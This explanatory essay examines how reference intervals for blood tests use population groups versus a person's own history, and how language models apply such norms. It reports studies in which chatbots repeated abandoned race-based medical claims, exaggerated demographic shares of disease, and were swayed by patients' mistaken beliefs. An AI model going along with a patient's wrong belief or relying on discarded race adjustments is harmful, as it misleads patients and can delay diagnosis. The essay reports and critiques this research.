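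In 2021, Inker and colleagues published a replacement equation without race and compared the options with directly measured filtration rates. The old equation overestimated the rate by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. Deleting the race adjustment made it underestimate the rate by 7.1 in Black participants. The new equation underestimated by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated by 3.9 in others, so it divides the error between the groups without eliminating it. Adding cystatin C, the marker that depends less on muscle, made the estimates more accurate and narrowed the gap between groups.

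In 2021, an American task force recommended the new equation for everyone, along with wider use of cystatin C. KDIGO's 2024 guideline also advises against using race but accepts other validated equations. Many European specialists prefer one developed on European patients. For the man with a creatinine of 1.4, the 2021 equation gives 61. That figure is still an estimate based on averages, and more than one in ten estimates from such equations differ from the measured rate by over 30%.

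### Sex-specific intervals during hormone therapy

For transgender people on hormone therapy, the dispute is over whether to use the interval for the sex recorded at birth, the interval for the person's affirmed gender, or a separate interval for transgender people. *Gender Reassignment and the Role of the Laboratory* (Ramasamy, 2024) reviews the evidence and finds that the appropriate interval depends on the test.

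The case for using the affirmed gender's interval is strongest for red blood cell tests, because testosterone increases red blood cell production. Haemoglobin in people taking testosterone resembles that of other men, and in people taking oestrogen it resembles that of other women. Ramasamy reports a suggestion that laboratories switch intervals once treatment is stable. A laboratory that kept using the female interval after someone started testosterone could wrongly flag their blood as too thick, and one that kept using the male interval after someone started oestrogen could wrongly flag anaemia. When people stopped testosterone, their haemoglobin took 17 weeks to return to the female range, so neither interval fits well for a few months.

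Guidelines also use the affirmed gender's range as a treatment target for the main hormone, testosterone or oestradiol. But several other reproductive hormones follow neither the male nor the female pattern during treatment, and Ramasamy favours transgender-specific interpretation for these. For tests that concern an organ, the issue is whether the patient has that organ. Transgender women usually still have a prostate, so a doctor has to consider prostate cancer whatever gender is on the patient's record.

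Kidney function is harder to assess because hormones change muscle mass and the standard equation has only two settings for sex. For a 30-year-old with a creatinine of 1.1, the 2021 equation gives 93 on the male setting and 69 on the female one. Neither setting was designed for someone whose muscle mass is changing. Ramasamy suggests a more direct measurement, such as collecting urine for 24 hours.

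For troponin, a marker of heart damage, a small study found that using the threshold for patients' sex at birth instead of the one for their affirmed gender would have reclassified 1.1% of them as having a heart attack. Ramasamy recommends that medical records store both gender identity and sex at birth. If a model is given only the word "female", it could refer to either.

### How much does a narrower group help?

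Even a well-chosen group contains people with very different baselines. *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* gives neutrophil counts for Black participants in UK Biobank, a large research database. The mean was 2,820 (standard deviation 1,020) for those who were Duffy-null and 4,430 (1,410) for the rest. Duffy status therefore accounts for at most about 30% of the total variance, whatever the mix of the two groups. The remainder comes from differences between people with the same status and from each person's own fluctuation. A Duffy-null person whose count is usually 4,500 could lose two-thirds of their neutrophils and still be inside the Duffy-null interval.

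The same arithmetic works for creatinine. If a label accounts for a share *s* of the variance between people's baselines, the between-person variation left within each group is

CV_G × √(1 − *s*)

If the CV_G is 15%, a label that accounts for 30% of the variance reduces it to 12.5% within each group. The index of individuality rises only from 0.30 to 0.36, far below the 0.6 at which the interval starts to be of some use for judging change. To reach 0.6, the label would have to account for 75% of the variance. A laboratory could try to reach that by combining labels such as age, sex and muscle mass, but each extra division needs another 120 healthy people.

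### How language models use group labels

A language model could make a subgroup interval easier to apply because it can read in a record that a patient is 28 weeks pregnant. It could also apply labels that doctors have abandoned. Omiye and colleagues found in 2023 that chatbots sometimes repeated race-based medical claims, including the old kidney adjustment.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested which patients models associate with which diseases. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to invent American patients with each of 18 conditions. For each condition, they ran ten versions of the prompt 100 times on each model, producing 36,000 cases in all. They then subtracted each group's real share of patients from its share in the invented cases.

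| Result | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median error for Black patients | +44 points | +31 points |
| Median error for White patients | −8 points | −21 points |
| Median error for women | −27 points | −23 points |
| Conditions with a racial group off by more than 20 points | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with gender off by more than 20 points | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

An earlier study using the same method found that GPT-4 had a median error of 15 points for Black patients, so models that reason at length before answering did no better than GPT-4.

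Some of this comes from inventing a typical patient every time. If 60% of people with a disease are women and a model always writes about a woman, each case is plausible but women are overrepresented by 40 percentage points. That fits the results for gender, where the models exaggerated the share of whichever gender was in the majority. It doesn't fit race as well, because always choosing the most common patient would usually produce too many White people. The models may have treated the group at highest risk as the group with the most patients. If a disease is twice as common among Black Americans, who make up about 13% of the population, as among other Americans, only about 23% of patients would be Black. In a sample of 20 cases, Docking and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 choose patients using phrases such as "more prevalent in" without giving figures.

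The study shows how two models from early 2025 write about imaginary patients. It doesn't show that either would misread a real patient's results. A model that exaggerates the link between sarcoidosis and Black patients might suggest the disease too readily for one person and too late for another, but nobody has tested that with these cases.

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave a model a patient to assess and changed only the pronouns. They took 2,000 medical questions, had physicians mark the decisive symptoms and conditions, and made extra versions that each left out one of them. The "he", "she" and "they" versions brought the total to about 69,000 items. GPT-4.1 explained its diagnosis for each, and a program scored how similar the explanations were in meaning, with 1 being the closest match.

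The average similarity between versions was about 0.85, and 5% of pairs scored below roughly 0.73 to 0.75. The researchers read 200 pairs near that cut-off for each comparison. The explanations differed in which symptom they stressed, the order of their steps, the tests they included, or only their tone. The researchers conclude that demographic assumptions appear to influence the model's reasoning even when the diagnosis stays the same.

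That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how similar GPT-4.1's answers are when it gets the same question twice with the same pronoun. Models vary their wording between runs, so two identical prompts might also produce a similarity of 0.85. Identical reasoning isn't always the right goal either. One of the conditions in the low-scoring pairs was hirsutism, male-pattern hair growth in a woman, so changing "she" to "he" changes the medical problem. A haemoglobin of 13 is ordinary for most women and slightly low for most men. If the question uses "they", a careful model might need to ask about the patient's sex.

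### When does a label add information?

A label is informative if it still helps predict a measurement after accounting for everything else known about the person. Race does not help predict neutrophil counts once Duffy status is known. In UK Biobank, Hibbs and colleagues found that Duffy-null people had counts about 1,400 lower than others, but Black and non-Black Duffy-null people differed by only about 50, which could easily be chance. In their American biobank, 36% of Black participants were not Duffy-null, and a sixth of Duffy-null participants did not identify as Black. Nationality is no better a guide to Duffy status, since Madkhali found that the Duffy-null share ranges from 27% to 78% across Saudi provinces.

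Suppose a Black woman asks a chatbot about a neutrophil count of 1,300. If it replies that low counts are normal for Black people, it may be right, but it has guessed her blood type from her race. If she isn't Duffy-null, her count is more than two standard deviations below the average for Black people without that blood type, and the reassurance could delay diagnosis of a drug reaction or a marrow disease. A better reply would mention Duffy-null status as a possible explanation, suggest testing for it, and ask about symptoms, medicines and earlier counts.

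Ten years of counts near 1,300 would show only that the count is usual for her, while a Duffy-null result would give a harmless explanation for it. Group information is most useful when changes in a person's body have made their own baseline out of date, as in early pregnancy or after starting testosterone.

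## How much should a person's own history count against the population's?

A narrower group gives a better starting point than the whole population. Once someone has earlier results of their own, a doctor or a language model has to decide how much weight to give them. Ten years of steady results are harder to dismiss than a single result, which could be a fluke. The standard statistical formula for setting this weight needs only the number of earlier results and the test's index of individuality.

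### Deriving the weight

Let σ_I be the standard deviation of one person's results around their baseline (including the assay's imprecision), and σ_G the standard deviation of baselines across people. The index of individuality (II) is σ_I/σ_G. Either the population mean or the average of the person's own *n* earlier results can serve as an estimate of their baseline. The population mean is typically wrong by about σ_G, so its error variance is σ_G². The person's own average has an error variance of σ_I²/*n*, because averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*.

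The most accurate mixture of two independent estimates weights each by the inverse of its error variance. That gives the personal mean a weight of

B = (*n*/σ_I²) / (*n*/σ_I² + 1/σ_G²) = *n*/(*n* + II²)

and the best estimate of the baseline is

B × personal mean + (1 − B) × population mean

The population mean counts as much as II² extra results from the person. That is a quarter of a result for a test with an index of 0.5, and nearly one and a half results for a test with an index of 1.2.

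The next result will miss this estimate for two reasons. The person fluctuates, with variance σ_I², and the estimate of the baseline is itself uncertain, with variance (1 − B)σ_G². The personal reference interval, which should hold the next result 95% of the time, is therefore

estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ_I² + (1 − B)σ_G²)

For someone with no earlier results, *n* and B are both 0. The estimate is then the population mean, and the range around it is ± 1.96 × √(σ_I² + σ_G²), the ordinary reference interval. As the record grows, B approaches 1 and the range narrows towards the personal mean ± 1.96σ_I.

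| Index of individuality | Earlier results | B | Width, as a share of the reference interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.94 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.41 | 91% |
| 1.2 | 4 | 0.74 | 84% |

A single earlier result should count four times as much as the population mean when the index is 0.5, but less than the population mean when the index is 1.2. At 1.2, even an unlimited number of earlier results would narrow the interval only to 77% of its original width.

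Creatinine has an index of about 0.3, so one earlier result gets a weight of 0.92. If person A's only earlier result is 0.7, the range for the next result is 0.60 to 0.85 mg/dL, and 1.1 is far outside it. After four results of 1.4, person B's range is 1.29 to 1.49, so another 1.4 is not alarming.

The formula also measures the size of population-norm bias. Anyone who gives A's earlier result a weight of 0.5 relies too much on the population. But it's also a mistake to give full weight to a single result from a test whose results fluctuate a lot.

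The pull towards the population mean corrects a real error. Suppose someone's first result on a test with an index of 1.2 is 20 points above average. Part of that excess is probably chance, so the best guess for the next result is only 8 points above average. If a doctor starts a drug between the two tests, the 12-point fall expected without treatment will look like the drug's effect. The reference change value, which compares two results directly, does not adjust for this. With one earlier result, the formula's range is 16% narrower than the reference change value's when the index is 1.2, but only 2% narrower for creatinine.

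### What has to hold for the formula to work

The derivation relies on results being normally distributed, if necessary after a transformation such as taking logarithms. It also relies on σ_I being the same for everyone, and on each person's results varying independently around a stable baseline. Ten creatinine results from one hospital stay all reflect the same illness, so they provide much less information about the person's usual level than ten results spread over ten years.

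The record should also consist of measurements taken when the person was well, using comparable methods. Doctors order many tests only when they suspect something, so a patient's record may mostly describe their illnesses. *Redefining cardiometabolic biomarkers in the big data era* (2026), a review, says that personal intervals need repeated measurements under analytically stable conditions.

A drifting baseline breaks the formula's assumptions, but this can help detect the drift. Suppose a person has one creatinine test a year, starting at 1.0 and rising by 4% each time. Each yearly rise is well below the reference change value of about 14%, and the result stays inside the reference interval until the eighth test. The formula compares each result with the whole record, so it flags the fifth result (1.17, against an upper limit of 1.16). It would also flag a harmless drift of the same size.

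### A trial on nine blood tests

*A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* (Røys, Viste and colleagues, 2025) tests the formula on albumin, creatinine, phosphate and six steroid hormones. In empirical Bayes, the starting belief about each person is the population's mean and spread, which researchers estimate from data and then treat as known. The method came from McIntosh and Urban's 2003 paper on cancer screening.

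The team obtained the population figures in two ways. One used eight years of routine results from a Norwegian hospital laboratory, covering between 1,986 and 185,488 patients per test. Many of those patients were ill, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the central peak of results, which presumably came from healthy patients, and dropped everything outside the central 99% of that peak. They then fitted a line predicting each result from the same patient's previous one.

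The slope of that line equals B when there is one earlier result. For example, if people who were 10 points above average on one test are typically 9.2 points above average on the next, the slope is 0.92. The slope was 0.92 for creatinine, 0.66 for albumin and 0.43 for cortisol. The creatinine slope matches the weight that the formula gives for an index of 0.3.

The other source was a conventional study of 30 healthy volunteers, who gave blood every week for ten weeks. Røys and colleagues tested both sets of figures on these volunteers. Since the volunteers were healthy, about 5% of their results should fall outside a well-calibrated 95% interval.

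| Test | Flagged, routine data: population → personal | Flagged, volunteer data: population → personal |
|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 4.7% → 0.3% | 2.7% → 5.0% |
| Creatinine | 0.7% → 1.0% | 5.4% → 3.0% |
| Phosphate | 5.4% → 3.7% | 4.7% → 5.7% |
| Cortisone | 7.1% → 3.9% | 7.1% → 5.5% |
| Cortisol | 3.9% → 3.1% | 11.7% → 16.4% |
| Testosterone | 3.1% → 2.4% | 6.3% → 6.3% |
| Androstenedione | 2.3% → 0.8% | 4.7% → 5.4% |
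| 17-hydroxyprogesterone | 0.0% → 5.5% | 17.3% → 9.4% |
| 11-deoxycortisol | 1.7% → 1.7% | 8.3% → 7.5% |

(The hormone figures are for men only.)

With the routine data, personal intervals flagged fewer results than population intervals on six tests and more on two. They could flag fewer despite being narrower because each was centred on that person's usual level. But the target was to flag 5% of results, and the personal intervals for albumin flagged only one in 298 (0.3%), which suggests they were too wide for people sampled under such controlled conditions. Routine results also vary with the time of day and the handling of the sample, and that extra variation widens the intervals, so a real change could go unflagged.

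With the volunteer data, the false-alarm rate for most tests was close to 5%, though the result is less impressive because the same 30 people supplied the figures and were used to check them. Cortisol still failed, as seven of 14 men had to be excluded before the rest fluctuated by similar amounts, so a shared σ_I is wrong for that hormone. All the volunteers were healthy, so the study measures false alarms but can't show whether personal intervals detect disease.

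### Do departures from a baseline predict harm?

Foy and colleagues, whose 20 years of Boston blood counts showed how stable baselines are, also looked at who died. They estimated each person's baseline, or setpoint, from at least five widely spaced outpatient counts. Then they compared two warning signs: a result outside the hospital's reference interval, and a result more than two average within-person standard deviations from the person's setpoint, as in the formula above.

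Departure from the setpoint had the stronger estimated link with death over the next ten years for every marker except the concentration of haemoglobin inside red cells. Most of the differences were statistically significant after adjustment for age, sex and the setpoint itself.

For white blood cells, the team compared each person's setpoint from 2002–2006 with their worst outpatient count in 2007. Mortality within a year was highest, at 6.9%, among people with a high setpoint and a low current count. It was 4.5% among those with a low setpoint and a high count. Using the year's worst value may explain some of this, because people who are already ill have more blood tests and so more chances of an extreme result. Still, this is good evidence that a departure from a person's own baseline can matter, at least for blood counts in generally healthy adults.

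### The case against a purely personal interval

A much larger study found evidence against relying on the person's record alone. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (Shah, Li and colleagues, May 2026) compared three kinds of interval on nearly two billion measurements from 30 common blood tests. Almost all came from 1.45 million adults at Clalit, Israel's largest health provider, and the rest from 98,432 intensive-care patients in the United States and 51,159 surgical patients in Seoul.

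The population interval was the standard printed one. The purely personal interval was the mean of the patient's main cluster of earlier results ± 2 standard deviations, with the standard deviation also calculated from that patient's results. The third interval came from NORMA, a model that combines the two.

| Patients | Abnormal by population interval | Abnormal by NORMA | Abnormal by purely personal interval |
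|---|---|---|---|
| Clalit outpatients | 29.6% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| US intensive care | 50.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |
| Seoul surgery | 35.1% | 42.5% | 57.0% |

A system that flags nearly half of outpatient results would be useless as an alarm, but two of the study's rules affect these numbers. Shah and colleagues counted every result outside the population interval as abnormal under all three methods, so a personal interval could add flags but never remove one. They also left out everyone whose own mean lay outside the population interval, to keep existing disease out of the baselines. That rule would exclude Person B and most people who get repeated false alarms. The study can therefore show that personal intervals add flags, but not how many existing flags they would remove.

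#### Why purely personal intervals flag so much

Much of the excess probably comes from estimating each person's fluctuation from only a few results. Five results can easily fall close together by chance, which makes the interval too narrow. If a perfectly stable person has five earlier results, an interval of their mean ± 2 standard deviations will flag about 14% of new results instead of 5%. With three earlier results, it will flag about 23%.

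Widening the interval to allow for this can make it wider than the population's. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective and consideration in the application of personalized reference intervals*, followed a 33-year-old woman in Beijing who had three earlier check-ups. With only three results, her limits had to be set about five standard deviations either side of the mean. That gave her a platelet interval of 94 to 341, compared with the population's 125 to 350, and lower limits below zero for two types of white cell. When the researchers used the average person's fluctuation instead of hers, the platelet interval was 185 to 249.

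The formula borrows the average σ_I in the same way, so it avoids this kind of overfitting. Shah and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods end up with the same problem, because the population's influence fades as results accumulate. With a shared σ_I, that influence fades only from the centre of the interval, which moves to the person's own mean. The width settles at ± 1.96σ_I, so a badly estimated spread never produces excess flags. The remaining risk is treating a long illness as the baseline.

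#### How NORMA uses the population

NORMA is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but it works on series of numbers instead of text. Shah and colleagues trained it on 3.4 million series of results from about 185,000 patients. Its input starts with the patient's age and sex and the name of the test, followed by the earlier results. Each result has the time since the previous one and a label of low, normal or high according to the population interval. The input ends with a query that specifies how far ahead to predict and which label the next result will have.

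In training, the query includes the next result's actual label. To produce a reference interval, the researchers set that label to "normal" and take the model's 95% range. This range estimates where the person's next result would fall if it were inside the population interval.

For A, with a history around 0.7, the range should sit near the lower end of the population interval, and a result of 1.1 would probably be outside it. For B, nearly all of the range should lie below 1.3, however many results of 1.4 are on record. The design deliberately keeps the model from treating a chronic disease as the patient's normal state, which works well for someone whose fasting glucose has been 140 for years. It would also keep raising false alarms about B, but the study couldn't measure this because it excluded people like B.

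NORMA's forecasts had a median error of about 6 across the tests (in each test's own units), compared with 7.3 for repeating the patient's last result and 8.4 for using the mean of all earlier ones. The personal mean did worst, which suggests that baselines were drifting in these patients, most of whom came from a hospital database. The formula gives old and new results equal weight, which is too simple for such patients.

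#### Did the flags predict anything?

In Clalit, people with creatinine outside the population interval died at 3.0 times the rate of others, after adjustment for age and sex. The ratio was 3.3 for NORMA's flags and 1.04 for purely personal ones. For haemoglobin, the ratios were 3.7 for the population interval, 3.7 for NORMA and 0.83 for purely personal flags, so people with a purely personal flag were slightly less likely to die. One possible reason is that people whose results hardly fluctuate get such narrow intervals that they are flagged often. Foy and colleagues found lower mortality among people whose blood counts fluctuated less.

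The Israeli and Boston findings may differ because the teams set the width differently. Foy and colleagues used the average person's fluctuation and found that departures predicted death, while Shah and colleagues used each patient's own fluctuation and found almost no link. The patients and the tests differed too, so the width may not be the whole explanation.

In intensive care, purely personal flags were linked to death about as strongly as the other flags for many tests. For creatinine, the mortality ratios were 1.9 for population flags, 2.0 for NORMA's and 2.0 for purely personal ones. Shah and colleagues' conclusion that purely personal flags carry little information about later harm therefore rests mainly on the outpatients.

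Their best evidence for NORMA comes from results inside the population interval, where only a personal comparison can raise an alarm. It flagged 12% of these results in Clalit, 9% in intensive care and 14% in Seoul, compared with 27%, 37% and 34% for the purely personal method. NORMA's flags were also somewhat more often followed by harm:

| Outcome per 100 flagged patients | NORMA | Purely personal |
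|---|---|---|
| Clalit: death within ten years | 30 | 24 |
| Clalit: chronic kidney disease | 46 | 39 |
| Intensive care: death in hospital | 13 | 10 |
| Intensive care: acute kidney injury | 16 | 15 |
| Seoul: unplanned intensive care | 31 | 25 |

The gap was much larger for creatinine in Clalit. Of every 100 patients flagged by NORMA's method, 57 developed chronic kidney disease, compared with 34 of every 100 flagged by the purely personal method.

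Results from intensive care are less encouraging for A's problem, a kidney injury hidden inside the population interval. Among patients whose creatinine was inside that interval, NORMA flagged 6% of those with acute kidney injury and 11% of those without it. The purely personal method flagged 23% and 26%. Both did worse than chance. However, each patient's baseline came from the first three-quarters of their measurements in intensive care, when some kidneys may already have been injured, so this is a poor test of how the methods would perform with a healthy baseline.

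#### Earlier warning, but equal ranking

In Clalit, 49% of the results that only NORMA flagged preceded a population flag, by a median of 8.7 months. The figures were 25% and 34.8 hours in intensive care, and 30% and 23.7 hours in Seoul. These lead times run to a later flag by the population interval, not to a diagnosis. Nearly 30% of all outpatient results are abnormal, so many people will eventually cross a limit even if an earlier warning meant nothing, and the study doesn't report how often unflagged people did so.

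Mean platelet volume, the test with the least training data, also distorts the Clalit total. NORMA flagged 88% of the results for this test, which accounts for 20 million of the 51 million extra flags.

The two methods ranked patients by risk almost equally well. Shah and colleagues measured this with the concordance index, the chance that a model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first.

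| Patients | Population interval | NORMA | Purely personal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clalit outpatients | 0.758 | 0.752 | 0.748 |
| US intensive care | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.562 |
| Seoul surgery | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.695 |

The population interval performed best every time, though by tiny margins. Each prediction also used the patient's age and sex, which are strong predictors of death, so the choice of interval could make little difference.

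Shah and colleagues conclude that anchoring a personal record to population data outperforms either one alone, and they warn against over-personalising. The comparison with purely personal intervals supports their conclusion. The comparison with population intervals is closer to a tie overall, and NORMA's advantage depends on the extra people it flags. Only a prospective trial can show whether doctors would help those people by acting on the flags, as the researchers acknowledge.

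### Usual is not the same as healthy

Every version of a personal interval tests whether someone has changed. Suppose a man's systolic blood pressure has been about 155 for ten years. Because his record is long, B is close to 1 and his personal interval is centred near 155. A reading of 157 is usual for him, but it is also high enough to damage his arteries and raise his risk of a stroke. If he starts treatment and his pressure falls to 125, the same interval will flag the improvement as a departure.

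A longer record makes this worse, because it makes the baseline more certain without showing whether it is safe. Hu and colleagues point out that diabetes, high uric acid without symptoms and anaemia from poor nutrition may all go undiagnosed for years.

Even a baseline inside the reference interval can carry risk. In Foy and colleagues' data, 14.6% of people whose red cells usually had a haemoglobin concentration between 33.5% and 34.5% died within ten years, compared with 10.5% of those between 34.5% and 35.5%. The two groups had nearly the same average age, and few doctors would worry about either value. American Scientist's *Redefining Normal* reports that people with high white-cell setpoints were more likely to develop type 2 diabetes and nearly twice as likely to die as similar people with low counts. A high setpoint may be a sign of some other problem, so these findings don't show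 that lowering it would help.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using personal and population intervals together. For blood pressure and glucose, a personal interval is better paired with a decision limit, such as the cut-off for diabetes, than with the population interval.

Deciding which earlier results belong in the baseline is harder. Hu and colleagues object to the obvious safeguard of discarding every result outside the population interval, because some people are stable and well out there. Doing so would erase B's entire record. They suggest removing a result only if it differs from its neighbours by more than the reference change value, or fails a similar test. That would exclude results from a brief infection but keep those from ten years of untreated high blood pressure, so somebody still has to judge whether the baseline is healthy.

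### Starting without a history

Someone with no earlier results is compared with the population interval by default. Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Is It You or Your Environment?*, propose starting from the person's genes instead. Both are executives at the company Dots-In, and their paper describes a framework without testing it on anyone. They focus mainly on wearable devices, which need roughly 7 to 30 days of data before a personal baseline stabilizes.

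The genetic estimate is

population mean + Σ *β*ᵢ*g*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a genetic variant that the person carries, and *β*ᵢ is the average change in the measurement per copy, taken from large genetic studies. As readings accumulate, the estimate gradually gives way to the person's own average.

Dey and Biswas illustrate the idea with heart-rate variability, the small differences in timing between heartbeats. Suppose two people have a reading of 55 milliseconds. If one person's genes predict 80, something may be suppressing their reading, such as lack of sleep. If the other's genes predict 30, the same 55 looks unusually good.

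Genes can't currently support predictions that far apart. Dey and Biswas call the genetic estimate weak and report that the variants found in the largest study explain only 0.9–2.6% of the variance in heart-rate variability. If their example of a normal range, 40 to 80 milliseconds, covers 95% of people, the standard deviation is about 10 milliseconds. Predictions from a genetic score that explains 2.6% of the variance would then have a standard deviation of 1.6 milliseconds, so nearly all of them would lie between 57 and 63. Each person's normal range would be about 1% narrower than the population's.

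Other traits aren't much more promising. The 5% of people with the most "morning" variants sleep just 25 minutes earlier than the 5% with the fewest.

The proposal also treats any gap between the reading and the genetic estimate as non-genetic, and so as a clue to sleep, stress or training. That doesn't follow when the score misses most of the genetic influence. Twin studies put the heritability of heart-rate variability at 47–64%, so genes the score leaves out could account for a large part of the gap.

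Dey and Biswas also want the genetic estimate to keep some weight permanently, about 30% in their illustration, but in the weighting formula the starting estimate's influence fades towards zero. If someone's genes suggest 60 but months of readings average 80, a permanent 30% weight would hold the estimated baseline at 74, which would be a new version of the bias the method should remove.

The errors would also affect some groups more than others, because most genetic studies used people of European ancestry and the effect sizes they found transfer poorly to people of other ancestries. Dey and Biswas ask developers to use ancestry-matched figures where they exist and to signal lower confidence where they don't.

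A single variant with a large effect is much more useful. Duffy-null status accounts for up to 30% of the variation in neutrophil counts, so it gives a far better starting point than the general mean. For most measurements, one earlier result from the same person is more informative than a genetic score. Even on a test whose index of individuality is 1.2, a single result accounts for 41% of the variance between people's baselines, while a score as good as the best one for heart-rate variability would account for about 6%.

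## Does giving the model the person's history fix its judgement?

Someone judging Person A's new creatinine result of 1.1 should give nearly all the weight to the earlier result of 0.7. A language model can do this only if it receives the earlier result and uses it. Developers can tell the model to use the baseline, give it the whole record, have it request missing history, calculate the baseline in ordinary code, or keep a lasting profile of the person. These remedies are listed roughly in order of how much they rely on the model, from most to least.

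### Telling the model to use the baseline

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "compare each result with this person's usual level before you look at the reference interval". This could work when the record is already in the context. The wording of Lee and colleagues' questions about wearable data made clear which standard to use, and the best models mostly applied it. But an instruction can't supply a missing baseline, and general instructions about how to weigh evidence worked poorly in a related experiment.

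In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied how giving a model its own earlier assessment of a patient affects its predictions. From intensive-care records in Boston, they chose 1,000 patients who later went on a ventilator and 1,000 similar patients who didn't. They took snapshots of each patient's measurements 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, stopping before any ventilation. At each snapshot, a model estimated the chance that the patient would go on a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the measurements alone and once with its assessment from the previous snapshot added.

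The earlier assessment made predictions less accurate overall. For the main model, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the error rose in 46.2% of 4,580 comparisons, fell in 30.3% and stayed the same in the rest, and the average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. Results were similar when the model predicted which patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure. On the ventilator task, the average error grew in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tried, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, and larger models weren't consistently better.

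Qwen3-8B was close to guessing, though. Given one snapshot that was followed by ventilation and one that wasn't, it assigned the higher risk to the right one about 54% of the time, with or without its earlier assessment. The earlier assessments also raised its risk estimates by 9.5 points on average. No more than half of the snapshots came from patients who later went on a ventilator, so a general upward shift would tend to increase the error at least as often as it reduced it. Some of the harm may come from that shift rather than from poor updating.

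In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the measurements identical and changed only the risk stated in the previous assessment. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 points on average. The stated risk was invented, and the model already had a summary of the last 24 hours of measurements, so it should have had almost no effect on the estimate. The average error was 59 points when the stated risk pointed the wrong way and 33 when it pointed the right way.

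Zeng and Zhang then tried two prompts. One told the model to judge the current measurements first and then consider the earlier assessment. The other warned that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the influence of the earlier assessment by less than 1.5 points. Neither made the estimates more accurate, and the warning increased the average error by 0.4 points. However, they tested the prompts only on Qwen3-8B with its visible reasoning switched off, so the model had nowhere to write down a first estimate. A stronger model that reasons at length might follow these instructions better.

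These results are not a reason to withhold a patient's history. A model reasons well when it uses A's earlier measurement of 0.7 to interpret the 1.1. But a model's note from last month that "this patient's kidneys are healthy" is a conclusion drawn from such measurements, and a model that treats it as additional evidence counts the same measurements twice.

### Supplying the raw record

Models respond when a patient's measurements change. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's previous values and the model's earlier assessment fixed, then made the new values better or worse. In the largest deterioration, the patient took 14 more breaths a minute, had an oxygen saturation 7 points lower and received 4 more litres of oxygen a minute. This change raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while an equal improvement lowered it by 26. Repeating the old values left the estimate unchanged 97% of the time.

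Part of the imbalance is arithmetic, because a risk of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. After Zeng and Zhang allowed for this, the model still responded more to moderate and large deteriorations than to improvements of the same size. That could make it slow to withdraw a false alarm. But the experiment can't show that the model compared patients with their own history, because a patient whose saturation drops by 7 points usually also moves away from the population's normal range. A model that used only that range would respond in much the same way.

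A long record brings the additional problem of finding what matters. In the intensive-care benchmark RealICU, Shen and colleagues gave models the record in four forms: everything so far, only the latest half-hour, the five half-hours that a text search judged most relevant, or a set of running notes that the system kept about the patient. One of the tasks was to say whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating compared with their recent condition. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

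| What the model received | Right about the patient's direction | Named at least one actual acute problem | Suggested at least one action physicians endorsed | Share of suggestions that were potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 29% | 51% | 40% | 30% |
| Latest half-hour | 23% | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| Five retrieved half-hours | 29% | 60% | 48% | 23% |
| Running notes | 31% | 87% | 68% | 47% |

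Giving the model the full record was hardly more useful than giving it only the latest half-hour, and the share of harmful suggestions was nearly twice as high. GPT-5.4 judged the direction of the patient's condition less accurately than if it had always answered "stable", the most common label. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 30% right with the full record and 46% with the notes.

When Shen and colleagues told Gemini how each stay ended, which the physicians already knew, it agreed with the physicians almost perfectly. They conclude that current systems have enough medical knowledge but are bad at combining evidence over time. They may be right, but hindsight also makes the task much easier, because the next day's results largely reveal whether a patient was getting worse.

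Retrieval is particularly weak at finding a patient's baseline because a text search tends to return passages that resemble the query. A search prompted by today's crisis may find earlier crises, but the model needs records from the patient's ordinary days. In A's case, that could be a single routine blood test that nobody had reason to comment on.

Access to a record also doesn't guarantee a steady judgement, as ChatGPT's grades from F to B for Geoffrey Fowler's heart health showed.

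### Asking for what is missing

When there is no record, a model has to ask the person questions, and it is hard to judge when to ask and when to stop. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research prototype, built on Gemini 2.0, that combines three specialised agents: one analyses data, one supplies medical knowledge and one coaches the user. In early tests, a coach that ran on a single prompt either gave advice before it had enough information or kept asking questions and never gave any.

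They added a separate module that decides when the coach has enough information, and had 31 people talk to both this coach and plain Gemini. Conversations with the new coach reached a natural end for 26 people, compared with 23 for plain Gemini. Participants also rated the new coach higher for taking their feedback into account, and three coaching experts preferred it on most measures. But these ratings measure coaching quality, so they don't show whether the coach would ask about a usual heart rate or an earlier blood test.

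Heydari and colleagues also designed the full system not to ask for anything the user's data already contain, such as how long they slept last week. That's a sensible rule for baselines too. Under Vera Zúñiga's method, described earlier, a question is also worth asking only if the answer could change the verdict. For someone with a creatinine of 1.1 and no record, a good question would be whether they have an earlier result from when they were well.

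### When the patient says "this is normal for me"

Often only the patient knows their baseline. A rower who says their pulse is always about 40 is probably right, and a model that ignored this would be a clear case of population-norm bias. The opposite risk is that the model accepts whatever the patient says.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how easily patients' mistaken beliefs mislead models. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in cases from 1,273 US medical licensing questions. In one version of each case, the patient described it neutrally. In the other, the patient was convinced of a wrong answer and emphasised whatever fitted it, but still included the contrary facts. Six models from OpenAI and Google talked with the patient for three rounds and then chose one of four answers.

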